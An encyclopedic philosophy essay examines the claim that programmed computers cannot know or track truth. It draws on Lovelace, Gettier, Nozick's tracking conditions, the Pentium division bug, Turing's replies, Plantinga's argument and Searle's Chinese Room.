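# Do computers know what they do? The claim that programmed systems do not track truth

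## What the claim says and what knowing requires

For about as long as computers have existed, people have said that a computer only does what someone programs it to do. Ada Lovelace wrote something close to this in 1843, about a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In everyday use, people usually add that because the machine merely carries out its program, it does not know what it is doing or track what is true, and that an argument it produces is worth nothing until a person vouches for it. Philosophers have examined the parts of this claim in the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of mind, and have recently applied that work to the systems behind chatbots.

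Taken apart, the thought consists of four statements:

1. A computer does what people program it to do.
2. So it does not know what it is doing.
3. So it does not track truth: its answers do not depend on the facts in such a way that different facts would have led to different answers.
4. So its arguments carry no weight of their own.

All four claims may be true of some machine, but the example of a pocket calculator shows that none of the three inferences is valid without further premises.

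The calculator multiplies by following a procedure that engineers wrote out. A child who multiplies by the method her teacher drilled into her also follows a procedure that somebody else worked out, and nobody concludes that she doesn't know that 7 × 8 is 56. So the origin of the procedure doesn't show that the calculator lacks knowledge. If it does lack knowledge, the reason must be something the child has that the calculator doesn't, such as beliefs or a grasp of what the numerals stand for.

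Suppose, then, that nothing in the calculator amounts to knowing. When someone enters 7 × 8, it shows 56, and when someone enters 7 × 9, it shows 63. The display depends on the product of the two numbers entered, in that a different product would have led to a different display. Statement 2 is true here and statement 3 is false.

For the last step, suppose a calculator has a faulty chip that makes it print figures at random, and it happens to print 8,633 = 89 × 97. Its output tracks nothing, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 with a pencil and so have a proof that 8,633 is not prime. The proof is valid even though the figures were printed at random. If the calculator had printed only "8,633 is not prime", that would have given no reason to believe it, because the only support would have been the machine's track record.

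### Three meanings of "knows what it does"

Statement 2 has a further trouble, which is that "knows what it does" can mean at least three things.

Knowing can mean having the fact stated in the output. A teacher who wants to find out how many pupils know the capital of Austria counts the ones who answer "Vienna" and doesn't ask for their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) gives this example, used by the philosopher John Hawthorne, as evidence for a "lightweight" sense of knowing that requires only true belief.

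Knowing can also mean being able to tell that the output is right. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man who takes a quiz on English history. Asked when Queen Elizabeth died, the man answers 1603, which is correct, but he thinks he is guessing. He gets most of the other questions right too, because he once learned these dates and never forgot them. Radford held that the man knows the date without believing it. Other philosophers argue either that he doesn't know it or that he does believe it. On any of these readings, he has retained the date but can't tell that he has.

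Knowing what one does can also mean being aware of doing it. A man who hums while he washes the dishes may hit every note and be surprised to learn that he was humming. Conversely, a clerk can be fully aware that she is adding a column of figures and have no idea whether the total is right.

The calculator has the fact that 7 × 8 is 56 only if a state of its circuits counts as having a fact. It can flag a division by zero, and an engineer could add a routine that repeats each multiplication by a second method and shows an error when the results differ. The calculator would still do only what people programmed it to do, but it would have a rudimentary way to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. The added routine gives no reason to think the calculator is aware. Some of the disagreement over whether computers know things probably arises because one side is thinking of awareness and the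 other of the pupils who answered "Vienna".

### Programmed and trained systems

A *programmed system* is a computer that follows rules people wrote out. A payroll program multiplies the hours someone worked by a rate, and applies a higher rate above forty hours because somebody wrote a line telling it to. If a payslip is wrong, a programmer can in principle find the faulty line or input. Such systems can still surprise the people who wrote them, who can read the rules but don't work out every consequence of a long list of them in advance.

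A *trained system* is one whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure has set. A system that reads handwritten digits, for example, receives each image as a grid of brightness values. It multiplies the values by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through several more rounds of similar arithmetic to produce ten numbers, one for each digit. The largest number determines its answer. The weights are random at first, so the answers are useless. The training procedure goes through thousands of images that people have labelled, measures how far the ten numbers are from the correct label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough of these adjustments, the system can read images of digits that it was not trained on. People wrote the arithmetic, the training procedure and the error measure,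 but nobody wrote a rule for telling a 3 from an 8, and a person who inspects the weights will not easily find one. Statement 1 is therefore ambiguous for such a system, because the computer performs every multiplication exactly as programmers specified, but the rule that separates 3s from 8s came from the images and the error measure.

A *language model* is a trained system that produces text piece by piece from the text so far. Given "The capital of Germany is", it assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next, a program picks one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. Developers first set the weights using a very large amount of existing writing and a score that improves as the model gives more probability to the piece that actually came next. Under this score, the right continuation is whatever the writer put there, true or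 not, though writers are nearly always right about the capital of Germany. Developers then adjust the weights further using other scores, such as human ratings or automatic checks of the answer.

### From justified belief to truth-tracking

The knowledge at issue is knowledge *that* something is so, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. For much of the last century, the definition under discussion was that a person S knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. The third condition excludes lucky guesses. If someone feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, they did not know that it would. A person can be justified in believing something without having argued for it. Most people know that five and five make ten, for example, though they have never tried to prove it.

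Edmund Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that justification, truth and belief are not enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of this. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it, but he plainly doesn't know it. Gettier assumes that one can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever one correctly deduces from it. Nearly all philosophers of knowledge now accept that cases like this one refute the definition of knowledge as justified true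 belief.

Smith seems to lack a proper link between his belief and the fact that makes it true, and much of the later work consists of attempts to say what that link is.

The simplest candidate is *reliability*, the share of a method's answers that are true. On the simplest version of the view, a true belief is knowledge when a reliable method produced it, though that may not be enough. A method's reliability depends on which answers are counted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* distinguishes local reliability, a method's record on one particular proposition, from global reliability, its record over a range of them. Its example is a person who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads that oranges are fruits, which is true and could hardly have been false, and the second reads that America is in Australia.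 The method is locally reliable for the proposition about oranges, even though it also produces false beliefs.

Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from his book of 1981, looked past the record to what would have happened had the facts been different. He kept truth and belief, dropped justification, and added two conditions:

- if P were not true, S would not believe P;
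- if P were true, S would believe P.

Nozick says that a belief meeting both conditions "tracks the truth". Philosophers call the condition that S wouldn't believe P if P were false *sensitivity*, and the condition that S would believe P if P were true *adherence*. Both concern situations close to the actual one. To show why adherence is needed even when P is true and S believes it, Nozick described a man floating in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain, giving him the belief that he is floating in a tank. He wouldn't believe this if he weren't in the tank, so sensitivity holds. But the scientists could as easily have given him the opposite belief while he was in the tank, so his belief doesn't respond to the fact and fails adherence.

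*Where Tracking Loses Traction*, Mitchell Barrington's paper criticizing the theory, explains a repair that the conditions still need. A grandmother sees her grandson running about and believes that he is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She knows that he is well, yet her belief fails sensitivity. Nozick responded by holding the method fixed. If P were false and S used method M to settle the question, S would not believe P by M; if P were true and S used M, S would believe P by M. If the boy had been ill and his grandmother had looked at him, she would have seen that he was ill. The revised conditions require us to specify her method. "Using her eyes", "looking at her grandson" and "watching him run about" all describe what she did, and Barrington points out that Nozick gave no principled way to choose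 among such descriptions.

According to the Stanford article, most philosophers of knowledge now reject sensitivity as a requirement, chiefly because of what it implies about sceptical possibilities. A man who can see his hands knows that he has them, and if he had lost them he would have noticed. But if a demon had taken his hands and were deceiving him about it, he would still believe that no demon was deceiving him. By Nozick's conditions, then, he knows that he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't the demon's handless victim. Nozick accepted this result, but few others have. The objection applies only to sensitivity as part of the definition of knowledge, so it is still reasonable to ask whether an instrument's answer would have changed if the fact had been different.

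The popular replacement for sensitivity is *safety*, which requires that the method could not easily have given a false answer. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have each defended it. In Sosa's wording, if S were to believe P, P would be true. This is the contrapositive of sensitivity. In ordinary logic a conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive, but conditionals about what would have happened are not always equivalent to theirs. Suppose that Olga would have gone to the party whether or not Boris did, and that Boris stayed away only to avoid Olga. Then it is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away. Safety theorists disagree about how much error to tolerate. Williamson and Sosa allow no false belief in any close situation, whereas Pritchard allows a few as long as they are not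 in the closest situations.

Arithmetic needs special handling under either condition. Because 7 × 8 is 56 in every possible situation, the sensitivity condition can't be tested, and a calculator jammed on 56 could never get 7 × 8 wrong. Pritchard's remedy is to ask whether the same method could easily have given a false answer to a *different* question. The jammed calculator fails this test because it would also give 56 for 7 × 9.

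### The stuck thermometer

Two thermometers hang side by side in a 20°C room. One works, but the other's needle jammed at 20 last winter. Maria glances at the jammed one, has no reason to doubt it, and believes that the room is at 20°C.

Hardly anyone would say that she knows the temperature, even though her belief is true and justified and so meets the three-part definition. Bertrand Russell had made the point earlier with the example of someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right.

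Suppose that over the year the room spends equal time at each of the eleven whole degrees from 15 to 25. The jammed needle is then right about 9 per cent of the time, and the working one nearly always. Maria's belief therefore fails the reliability test if her method is reading this particular thermometer, but if her method is reading thermometers in general, most of which work, then it is reliable and her belief passes.

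If the method is again reading this thermometer, Maria's belief meets Nozick's adherence condition but not his sensitivity condition. It meets adherence because if the room is at 20, she will believe that it is. It fails sensitivity because if someone had opened a window and let the room cool to 17, the needle would still have stood at 20. The belief is not safe either, because the room could easily have been at 19. If she had looked at the working thermometer, the needle would have moved with the temperature and her belief would have passed all these tests, provided she believed only that the room was at about 20, since a scale in whole degrees can't support a belief about tenths.

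If both instruments are moved to a museum store where a climate system holds the air at 20°C all year and very seldom fails, the jammed needle is almost always right, so it is highly reliable. It is also safe, because the air could not easily have been at any other temperature. But it still isn't sensitive, because it would have read 20 even if the store had been at 15. An instrument can therefore give a long run of correct readings without responding to the temperature at all. More readings in the same store won't reveal this, but warming the bulb with a hand will. Similarly, when a computer answers a set of test questions correctly, its score measures its reliability on questions of that sort. To find out whether its answers depend on the facts, someone has to vary the facts.

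In these cases, Maria is the one who knows or fails to know. Without her, the working thermometer would still show the right temperature, and it would have shown a different one if the room had been colder. It meets Nozick's conditions if we replace "believes" with "shows". Much of the dispute about computers is about whether that replacement is allowed.

Whether a language model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge, even when its answers stay the same. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked a small version of Meta's Llama 3 a few questions about platypuses. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. It did not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the system believes. It did know this if knowledge is a true belief plus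 a sound explanation, because it gave a sound explanation when asked. This is only an illustration, since it rests on a few questions to one small model.

The same researchers surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Few in either group denied that something non-human can know things, though they may have been thinking of animals. On whether language models know anything now, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent yes, while 31 per cent of the computer scientists said no and 34 per cent yes. More thought that such models could know things in theory, including 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists. These are opinions from 2024, but they show how little agreement there was about language models.

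People disagree about several things. One is whether the credit for a machine's right answer belongs to the machine or to the people who built it. Another is whether a machine can believe that a room is at 20°C if the figure "20" means something only to whoever reads it. A third is whether knowing takes anything more than giving an answer that depends on the facts in the right way.

Trained systems raise questions that the calculator did not. Do the scores used in training, and the tools a system can consult, make its answers depend on the truth or on what people tend to write and approve of? Is there any difference inside a language model between true statements and false ones, and can the model report correctly on its own workings? If a reader can check every step of a machine's argument, does it matter whether the machine knew anything? If she can't, what would entitle her to believe the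 conclusion?

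## The view that a computer's correctness belongs to its makers

When a calculator shows 56 for 7 × 8, one can give all the credit to the engineers who designed its circuits. On this view, the calculator is no more responsible for getting the answer right than a rubber stamp is for printing the correct address.

Lovelace gave the view its classic wording in her note on Babbage's Analytical Engine: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She held that the engine could follow an analysis but not anticipate any truths, and that its job was to make available what people already knew. Mark Halpern, who joined IBM as a programmer in 1957, still defends this statement in full in *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay of about 2020. He finds two claims in her sentence: a computer can do *only* what we know how to instruct it to do, and it can do *all* of that. He uses the second claim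 to explain why computers keep producing impressive results, since people keep finding new procedures. Halpern regards a program as preserved human thought, and the computer as just the first machine that runs long procedures quickly and cheaply. He compares people who locate the thinking in the machine to someone expecting to find an orchestra inside a CD player.

The view is attractive because a random tangle of wires would almost never multiply correctly. If a calculator multiplies correctly year after year, somebody must have understood multiplication well enough to build it.

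### From Haldane's chemistry to Popper's computers

Philosophers took up this thought while arguing about whether the mind is wholly physical. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thoughts, he had no reason to think his beliefs were true. "They may be sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically." He would then also have no reason to believe that his brain consisted of atoms, so materialism would remove the grounds for accepting it.

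Haldane later changed his mind, in two stages. In *Why I am a Materialist*, Haldane (1940) recalled his old worry about what could guarantee that thoughts were logical if they depended on chemical processes. He credited Engels, Lenin and the research of the previous fifteen years with resolving his difficulties. Physiologists had found, for example, that a nerve fibre from the skin fires more often as the pressure on the skin increases. Such findings made it plausible to him that minds are brain processes that reflect the world outside. But they concern perception, and his original complaint was about logic. He answered that complaint only in 1954, in the article "I Repent an Error", after the Christian writer C. S. Lewis had quoted the 1927 passage in a book against naturalism. According to a summary that the philosopher Victor Reppert (2023) passes on in *Haldane vs. Haldane*, Haldane argued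 that computers act according to the laws of physics and yet in full accordance with the laws of logic, and that the brain may be like a computer in this respect.

This reply is decisive against what Haldane said in 1927. If obeying physics ruled out obeying logic, no machine could do logic, but by 1954 several did.

In *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism* (1977), the philosopher Karl Popper accepted the computer as a counterexample to Haldane's argument and revised the argument to account for it. He traced Haldane's idea back to Epicurus, who had complained that a man who says everything happens of necessity can't criticize anyone for denying it, since the denial also happens of necessity. Popper wrote his version as a dialogue between an interactionist, who thinks that mind and body act on each other, and a physicalist. *Materialism Criticized*, the chapter containing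 the dialogue, defines physicalism as the view that physical theories alone can explain every physical process. The interactionist grants that a computer obeys both physics and logic, but replies that human minds designed it to do so, using much logical and mathematical theory, and that such an object is hard to build. On this account, the computer shows that a physical object can follow logic when a mind designs it to, but leaves open whether one ever would otherwise.

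William Hasker called a computer "merely an extension of the rationality of its designers and users", and said that it is no more an independent source of insight than a television set is of news. Reppert (2007), in *The computer objection*, quotes him and applies the point to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Reppert argues that physical causes alone produced the win only if the programmers, who included a grandmaster, are themselves wholly physical, which is the question in dispute. This is fair, but assuming that the programmers' insight was more than physical also begs the question, so Deep Blue's win can't settle whether materialism is true.

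In *Why Lewis Wouldn't Buy the Computer Argument* (2014), Reppert borrows Lewis's distinction between *ratio*, reasoning step by step, and *intellectus*, simply seeing that something is so. A person simply sees, for instance, that if A and B both equal C, then they equal each other. Reppert says computers do the steps very well, but the programmers and builders supply the insight. A reader developed the idea in a comment under the post, using the example of a balance. If someone puts two ball bearings in one pan and three in the other, the beam tips, but the reader says the balance hasn't calculated anything. Adding levers, shrinking the device until it is invisible and speeding it up would not change this, the reader argues, because the builder did all the calculating.

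Reppert imagines a world without chess in which two computers appear by magic in the Gobi desert. They go through all the physical states that computers running the chess programs Fritz and Shredder went through in their last game. Reppert holds that no chess game takes place, because a move such as rook to f6 has meaning only for the people who play or watch.

Reppert seems right that the computers in the desert aren't playing chess. But they have neither makers nor users, so the example can't show which of these a game requires, and his own explanation mentions players and spectators, not designers. Chess is also an unusual case because its rules are a human convention, whereas temperature is not. If a sealed glass tube of mercury appeared in the same desert in the same way, the column would still rise in the afternoon and fall at night. Without a scale, it wouldn't represent the air temperature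 as 20°C. John Searle and Fred Dretske went on to dispute whether a machine's states can ever represent anything without an interpreter.

### Three readings of "programmed to do"

The slogan that a computer only does what people program it to do can refer to what the hardware does, what the code specifies, or what the designer meant. These usually agree, and differ only when there is a fault.

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium chip was getting some divisions wrong. The best-known example is 4195835 divided by 3145727. The correct result is 1.33382045 to eight decimal places, but the Pentium gave 1.33373907. The division circuit looked up values in a table, and some of the entries were missing.

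Whether the chip did what people had programmed it to do depends on what that means. If it means what the hardware does, then the chip did, because the currents followed the actual wiring. But currents do that in every machine, so on this reading nothing a computer does could count as a mistake, and a falling stone also does what it is programmed to do. If it means what the code says, then the chip did not, because a spreadsheet that contained an instruction to divide those two numbers did not get their quotient. The chip also did not do what its designers meant. Code and intention can differ too. If a payroll programmer types 4 where she meant 40, the machine follows her code and pays everyone overtime from the fifth hour.

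Makers can claim credit for a right answer only to the extent that the machine does what they meant it to do. If that is what the slogan means, it is false whenever a program has a bug. I suspect it sounds undeniable because people go back to reading it as a claim about hardware, which is true but has no bearing on credit.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) draws a related distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine do something its designers did not intend. An error of conclusion is possible only once someone attaches a meaning to the output. A machine in perfect working order could make one by typing the false equation "0 = 1". The Pentium's wrong quotient was an error of conclusion. Whether it was also an error of functioning depends on whether "the design" means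 the table the engineers worked out or the pattern that went into the chips. Every chip made from that pattern gave the same wrong quotient with nothing broken.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) makes a more radical point, that a machine's physical behaviour alone does not fix which function it computes. The argument can be applied to the Pentium by defining a function, "pivision", that agrees with division wherever the Pentium divides correctly and elsewhere takes whatever value the Pentium gives. The chip makes some errors if it is computing division and none if it is computing pivision, and its physical behaviour does not settle which it is computing. A flawless chip would raise the same problem, because it would handle only finitely many pairs of numbers before it wore out, and infinitely many functions agree on those pairs and differ elsewhere. It doesn't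 help to say that the chip *would* have divided the other pairs correctly if it had not broken down, because what counts as breaking down depends on what the chip was supposed to compute. For Kripke, that depends on the program as the designer intended it.

This gives the makers a larger role than Lovelace did, since without them there is no fact about whether the machine is right or wrong. But Kripke's argument was mainly about people. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, her answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing about her settles which function she meant by "plus". A designer's intention can therefore settle what the Pentium was computing only if something settles what the designer intended. Defenders of the makers' view may well think that minds mean things in a way that no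 machine can, but they need a separate argument for that.

Popper has his interactionist ask, more simply, what computers and brains fall short of when they fail. The physicalist suggests other computers or logic textbooks, but these contain mistakes too. Another suggestion is the standards nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. The interactionist then asks whether logicians accept these standards because they are valid, or whether they are valid because logicians accept them. The physicalist finally suggests that valid reasoning is whatever has proved useful for survival. But one can validly infer "1 = 1" from a very useful theory, and this conclusion is true but useless, so validity and usefulness differ.

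Popper places the standards in what he calls World 3, the realm of products of thought such as theories and proofs, which he considers real but not physical. He points out that two computers can both work according to logic however much they differ physically, while two others can differ in one tiny physical detail and only one of them does. He concludes that materialism can't claim the support of rational argument, though he doesn't claim to have refuted it. A materialist might reply that an inference can be valid without any non-physical object making it so.

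Whoever is right about that, Popper's answer is a problem for the view that correctness belongs to the makers. If the standard is independent of anyone's mind, the designers can also fall short of it, as Intel's did. Multiplying 1.33373907 by 3145727 gives a number about 256 short of 4195835, so the chip's quotient is wrong whatever anyone at Intel thought. The designers' intention may settle that the chip was supposed to divide, but it does not affect what the correct quotient is.

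### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing quoted Lovelace's note and gave two replies to it. The better known is that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He foresaw the retort that the surprise was a creative act of his own mind and no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. He thought the retort appealed to people because they wrongly assumed that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind.

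Halpern objects that surprise is a poor guide to anything. An audience expects a stage magician to make his elephant vanish, and would be much more surprised if it were still there. He is right that surprise mostly reflects what the surprised person expected, but the point about consequences doesn't depend on surprise. Elsewhere in his paper, Turing mentions the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A programmer can write a few lines that start at 51 and try each number in turn. The program stops at 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. She understood the test, but she didn't know which number would pass it until the machine printed 81. She deserves the credit for choosing a sound method, but the answer can't have come from her own knowledge. Turing rejected the assumption that would make her "already acquainted" with 81, in Lovelace's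 phrase, merely because it follows from things she knew.

Turing's other reply was that machines can learn. Instead of writing a program that imitates an adult mind, he proposed writing one that imitates a child's and then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He had taught one simple machine a few things this way, though he didn't count the experiment as a real success. The teacher of such a machine, he wrote, would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing saw that a learning machine looks paradoxical, since a machine's rules of operation are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, and compared this to the way laws come and go under the Constitution of the United States. The fixed rules that Lovelace's defenders can always point to don't contain the answers, just as they didn't for the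 system that reads handwritten digits. By 1960 Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener were arguing over much the same point.

Halpern extends Lovelace's claim to modern learning programs. He says a program that has learned to pick out pictures of cats might be responding to a single pixel that happened to be lit in every cat picture it was given. Once investigators find out what such programs respond to, he predicts, people will see them as just more software. Perhaps they will, but this prediction is about whether people will call what the programs do thinking. While nobody knows which feature the cat program uses, nobody can have built in the insight that cats have it, so the explanation of the calculator's correctness doesn't apply. The pixel example is still a good warning, because a program that relied on such a pixel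 would be like the jammed thermometer in the museum store.

### Whether the origin of a device settles whether it tracks

The person who made Maria's working thermometer knew how its parts expand with heat and where to put the marks on the scale. He did not know that her room would be at 20°C this evening, and he may have been dead for years. Even if he were convinced that her room was at 30°C, the needle would still point to 20, because the reading depends on the temperature of the room and not on his opinion of it.

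Unlike the thermometer, a television set relays what somebody in the studio says, so if the newsreader gets a name wrong, the viewers hear the wrong name. Hasker's comparison therefore suits a chess program that replays an opening from a grandmaster's book, but not one that works out a position nobody has seen before. The balance with the ball bearings is like the thermometer, because its builder wasn't there when someone loaded the pans and so can't have calculated which would hold more.

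The maker still matters. If he had painted the scale two degrees too low, every reading would be wrong, and we can't explain why the readings are right without mentioning that he did his job properly. The reading depends on both the room's temperature and the maker's skill. Hasker and Reppert are right about the skill, but it doesn't follow that the instrument fails to track the temperature.

Richard Taylor argued in 1963 that design matters more than this. He imagines a traveller who sees stones arranged to spell out a message from British Railways welcoming her to Wales. She would be irrational to take the stones as evidence that she was entering Wales while also believing that they had landed that way by accident. Taylor thought it was likewise irrational to trust our senses as guides to the world while believing that they had no purposeful origin. Graham Oppy, who opposes such arguments,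 replies in his survey *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason* that the two cases are different. He says the traveller is irrational because she sees no explanatory connection between the stones and the border. A designer can provide such a connection, but so can other things.

Some species of cricket, for example, chirp faster in warm weather, so regularly that a listener can estimate the temperature by counting the chirps. Nobody built or calibrated the cricket, and its chirping would still follow the temperature if nobody had ever noticed. If we replace "believes" with "chirps", as we did with "shows" for the thermometer, the cricket meets Nozick's conditions about as well as a cheap thermometer does.

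A device's origin does affect whether someone has reason to trust it *before* testing it. A buyer who knows that a competent firm made her thermometer can reasonably rely on it without testing it first. If she had found it on a beach and knew nothing about it, she would have to compare it with something first.

### Natural selection and Plantinga's answer

If a calculator's correctness belongs to whatever shaped it, then a child's correctness seems to belong to whatever shaped the child. Popper has his physicalist raise this objection. Brains are largely products of natural selection, and a teacher works on a pupil somewhat as a designer works on a computer, yet nobody credits natural selection with a child's correct sums.

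The natural reply is that the engineers understood arithmetic, whereas natural selection involves no understanding, so the child's correct answers can't be credited to an earlier mind. This makes the child's knowledge depend on her not having a designer. Christians such as Lewis, who believe that God made human minds, can hardly say that a designer's understanding deprives the thing he designs of its own. To hold that the child knows arithmetic and the calculator doesn't, they need a difference other than design, such as the child's grasp of what the numerals stand for.

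Oppy also answers the general argument that physical causes leave no room for reasons. In the version he takes from Reppert's work, the first premise is that no belief is rationally inferred if non-rational causes can fully explain it. The second is that, according to naturalism, the view that all causes are natural, such causes can fully explain every belief. Oppy accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He thinks that beliefs are certain brain states, shaped by a person's history and connected to her surroundings. If so, an explanation in terms of earlier brain states may also be an explanation in terms of earlier rational beliefs, because the two describe the same things. Hasker thinks that this requires a suspicious harmony between what helps an organism survive and what represents the world accurately. Oppy replies that a belief needs no such harmony to be identical with a brain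 state, just as lightning needs none to be an electrical discharge.

Alvin Plantinga accepted the comparison with natural selection and used it against naturalism. Oppy sets out a version from 2011. Let N be naturalism, let E be the claim that we and our cognitive faculties came about as evolutionary theory describes, and let R be the claim that the faculties behind our metaphysical beliefs are reliable. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

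1. The probability of R, given N and E, is low.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a *defeater* for R, that is, a reason to stop believing it.
3. Anyone with a defeater for R has a defeater for all her other metaphysical beliefs, including N and E themselves.
4. If accepting N and E gives someone a defeater for N and E, then the combination is self-defeating and nobody can rationally accept it.
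5. So nobody can rationally accept N and E together.

The usual support for the first premise is that natural selection favours useful behaviour, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. J. P. Moreland, who made a similar argument in 1987, suggested that an organism could survive if it saw blue things as red and large things as small, as long as it did so consistently. Oppy finds this highly implausible for size. Animals that mistake large things for small ones will fight, flee from and eat the wrong things, and animals that see size correctly will outlive them. A frog catches flies because its brain states match the positions of flies well enough. This reasoning looks right for medium-sized objects close at hand, but it is much less convincing for metaphysics, where mistaken views rarely affect survival.

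Oppy agrees about metaphysics, and puts the reliability of our metaphysical faculties at close to zero because metaphysicians agree about almost nothing. But he thinks theists face the same problem, since metaphysicians would disagree just as much if theism were true. He adds that one can hold metaphysical beliefs with modest confidence and still doubt that one is reliable. The arithmetic supports him, since someone with a hundred independent beliefs, each of which she considers 55 per cent likely, should expect about 55 to be true and should give only about one chance in a thousand to more than 70 being true.

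This helps a cautious naturalist more than a confident one. Oppy says that a person may have very good reasons for high confidence in a metaphysical belief such as naturalism. Plantinga can answer that the person weighs those reasons with the same faculties whose reliability is in doubt.

The difficulty is real for people, because nobody can test all her faculties at once without using some of them. But people can test a device against the facts by means that don't depend on it, whether natural selection, an engineer or an accident produced it. To check a computer's division, a user can multiply the quotient by the divisor, or run the same division on an older machine, which is how Nicely came to suspect the Pentium.

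## The view that symbols mean nothing to the machine

Someone who speaks no Hungarian can learn a Hungarian sentence by heart and hear from a friend she trusts that it is true. She then knows that the sentence is true. But if it says that the last tram leaves at midnight, she still doesn't know that the last tram leaves at midnight. Several philosophers think that a computer is in a worse position than hers, because she at least understands her friend. Their argument has three premises:

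1. To know that something is so, one must grasp what the statement of it says.
2. A computer handles symbols only by their shape.
3. Nothing that handles symbols only by their shape grasps what they say.

If all three are true, a computer knows nothing, whoever deserves the credit for its right answers.

"Shape" covers any physical feature that the machine responds to, such as a voltage. The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* gives the example of the token "knife", which for a computer is only a pattern of bits. For a person, a knife means one thing next to a pot of jam and another in the hand of a jealous lover. The computer's token has only *derived meaning*, which a symbol has because someone interprets it. The philosopher John Haugeland's "problem of original meaning" is how a computer could act intelligently if its tokens mean nothing to it.

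### The Chinese Room

The third premise is known mainly from a thought experiment by Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He aimed it at programs like those that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Such a program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story never says so, because it also stores general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that a program like this literally understands the story. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the general claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind.

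Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the shapes he hands back answers. The English rules are the program. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

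The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those as any English speaker would. Nobody reading the two sets of answers could tell that he understands only one of the languages. He knows that the English story is about a hamburger, but the Chinese one looks to him like squiggles. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese story. So running the program can't be enough for understanding. Searle wrote that symbols handled in this way "have only a syntax but no semantics".

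This conclusion is narrower than the claim that machines can't think. Searle denied only that anything could understand *simply because* it runs the right program. He held that people are machines that think, and that an artificial device with the causal powers of a brain could think too. Whether it would need the same chemistry as a brain was, he thought, an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

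The argument also applies to trained systems. Searle considered a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, he imagined the man opening and closing valves on a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The man could also work through a language model's arithmetic with a pencil. A model with a billion weights needs very roughly a billion multiplications for each piece of text, so at one every ten seconds he would take about three hundred years to produce a single piece. He would understand no more at the end than he did with Schank's rules.

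The argument also does not show that programmed systems fail to track truth. If the people outside had handed in a story about a customer who is delighted with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, the rules would have led the man to hand back the Chinese for "yes". His answer depends on what happened in the story, whether or not he knows there is a story.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

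Many people reply to Searle that the whole system may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols.

Searle's first response to the systems reply is to let the man memorize the whole system and work outdoors. Nothing in the system is then outside the man, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, Searle says, no part of him can. That doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's brain, for example, weighs less than two kilograms, but the man doesn't. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes a version of the systems reply by the philosopher Ned Block that fits the revised story. According to Block, the man is a system that understands English, and he is unknowingly running a second system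 that understands Chinese. He would say no if someone asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, but the rules might well produce a yes if the question were in Chinese.

Searle's better response is to compare the two supposed systems. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only the rule that a certain squiggle follows another. Searle sees no reason to call that understanding except that it produces the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute. He adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since digestion can be described as information processing.

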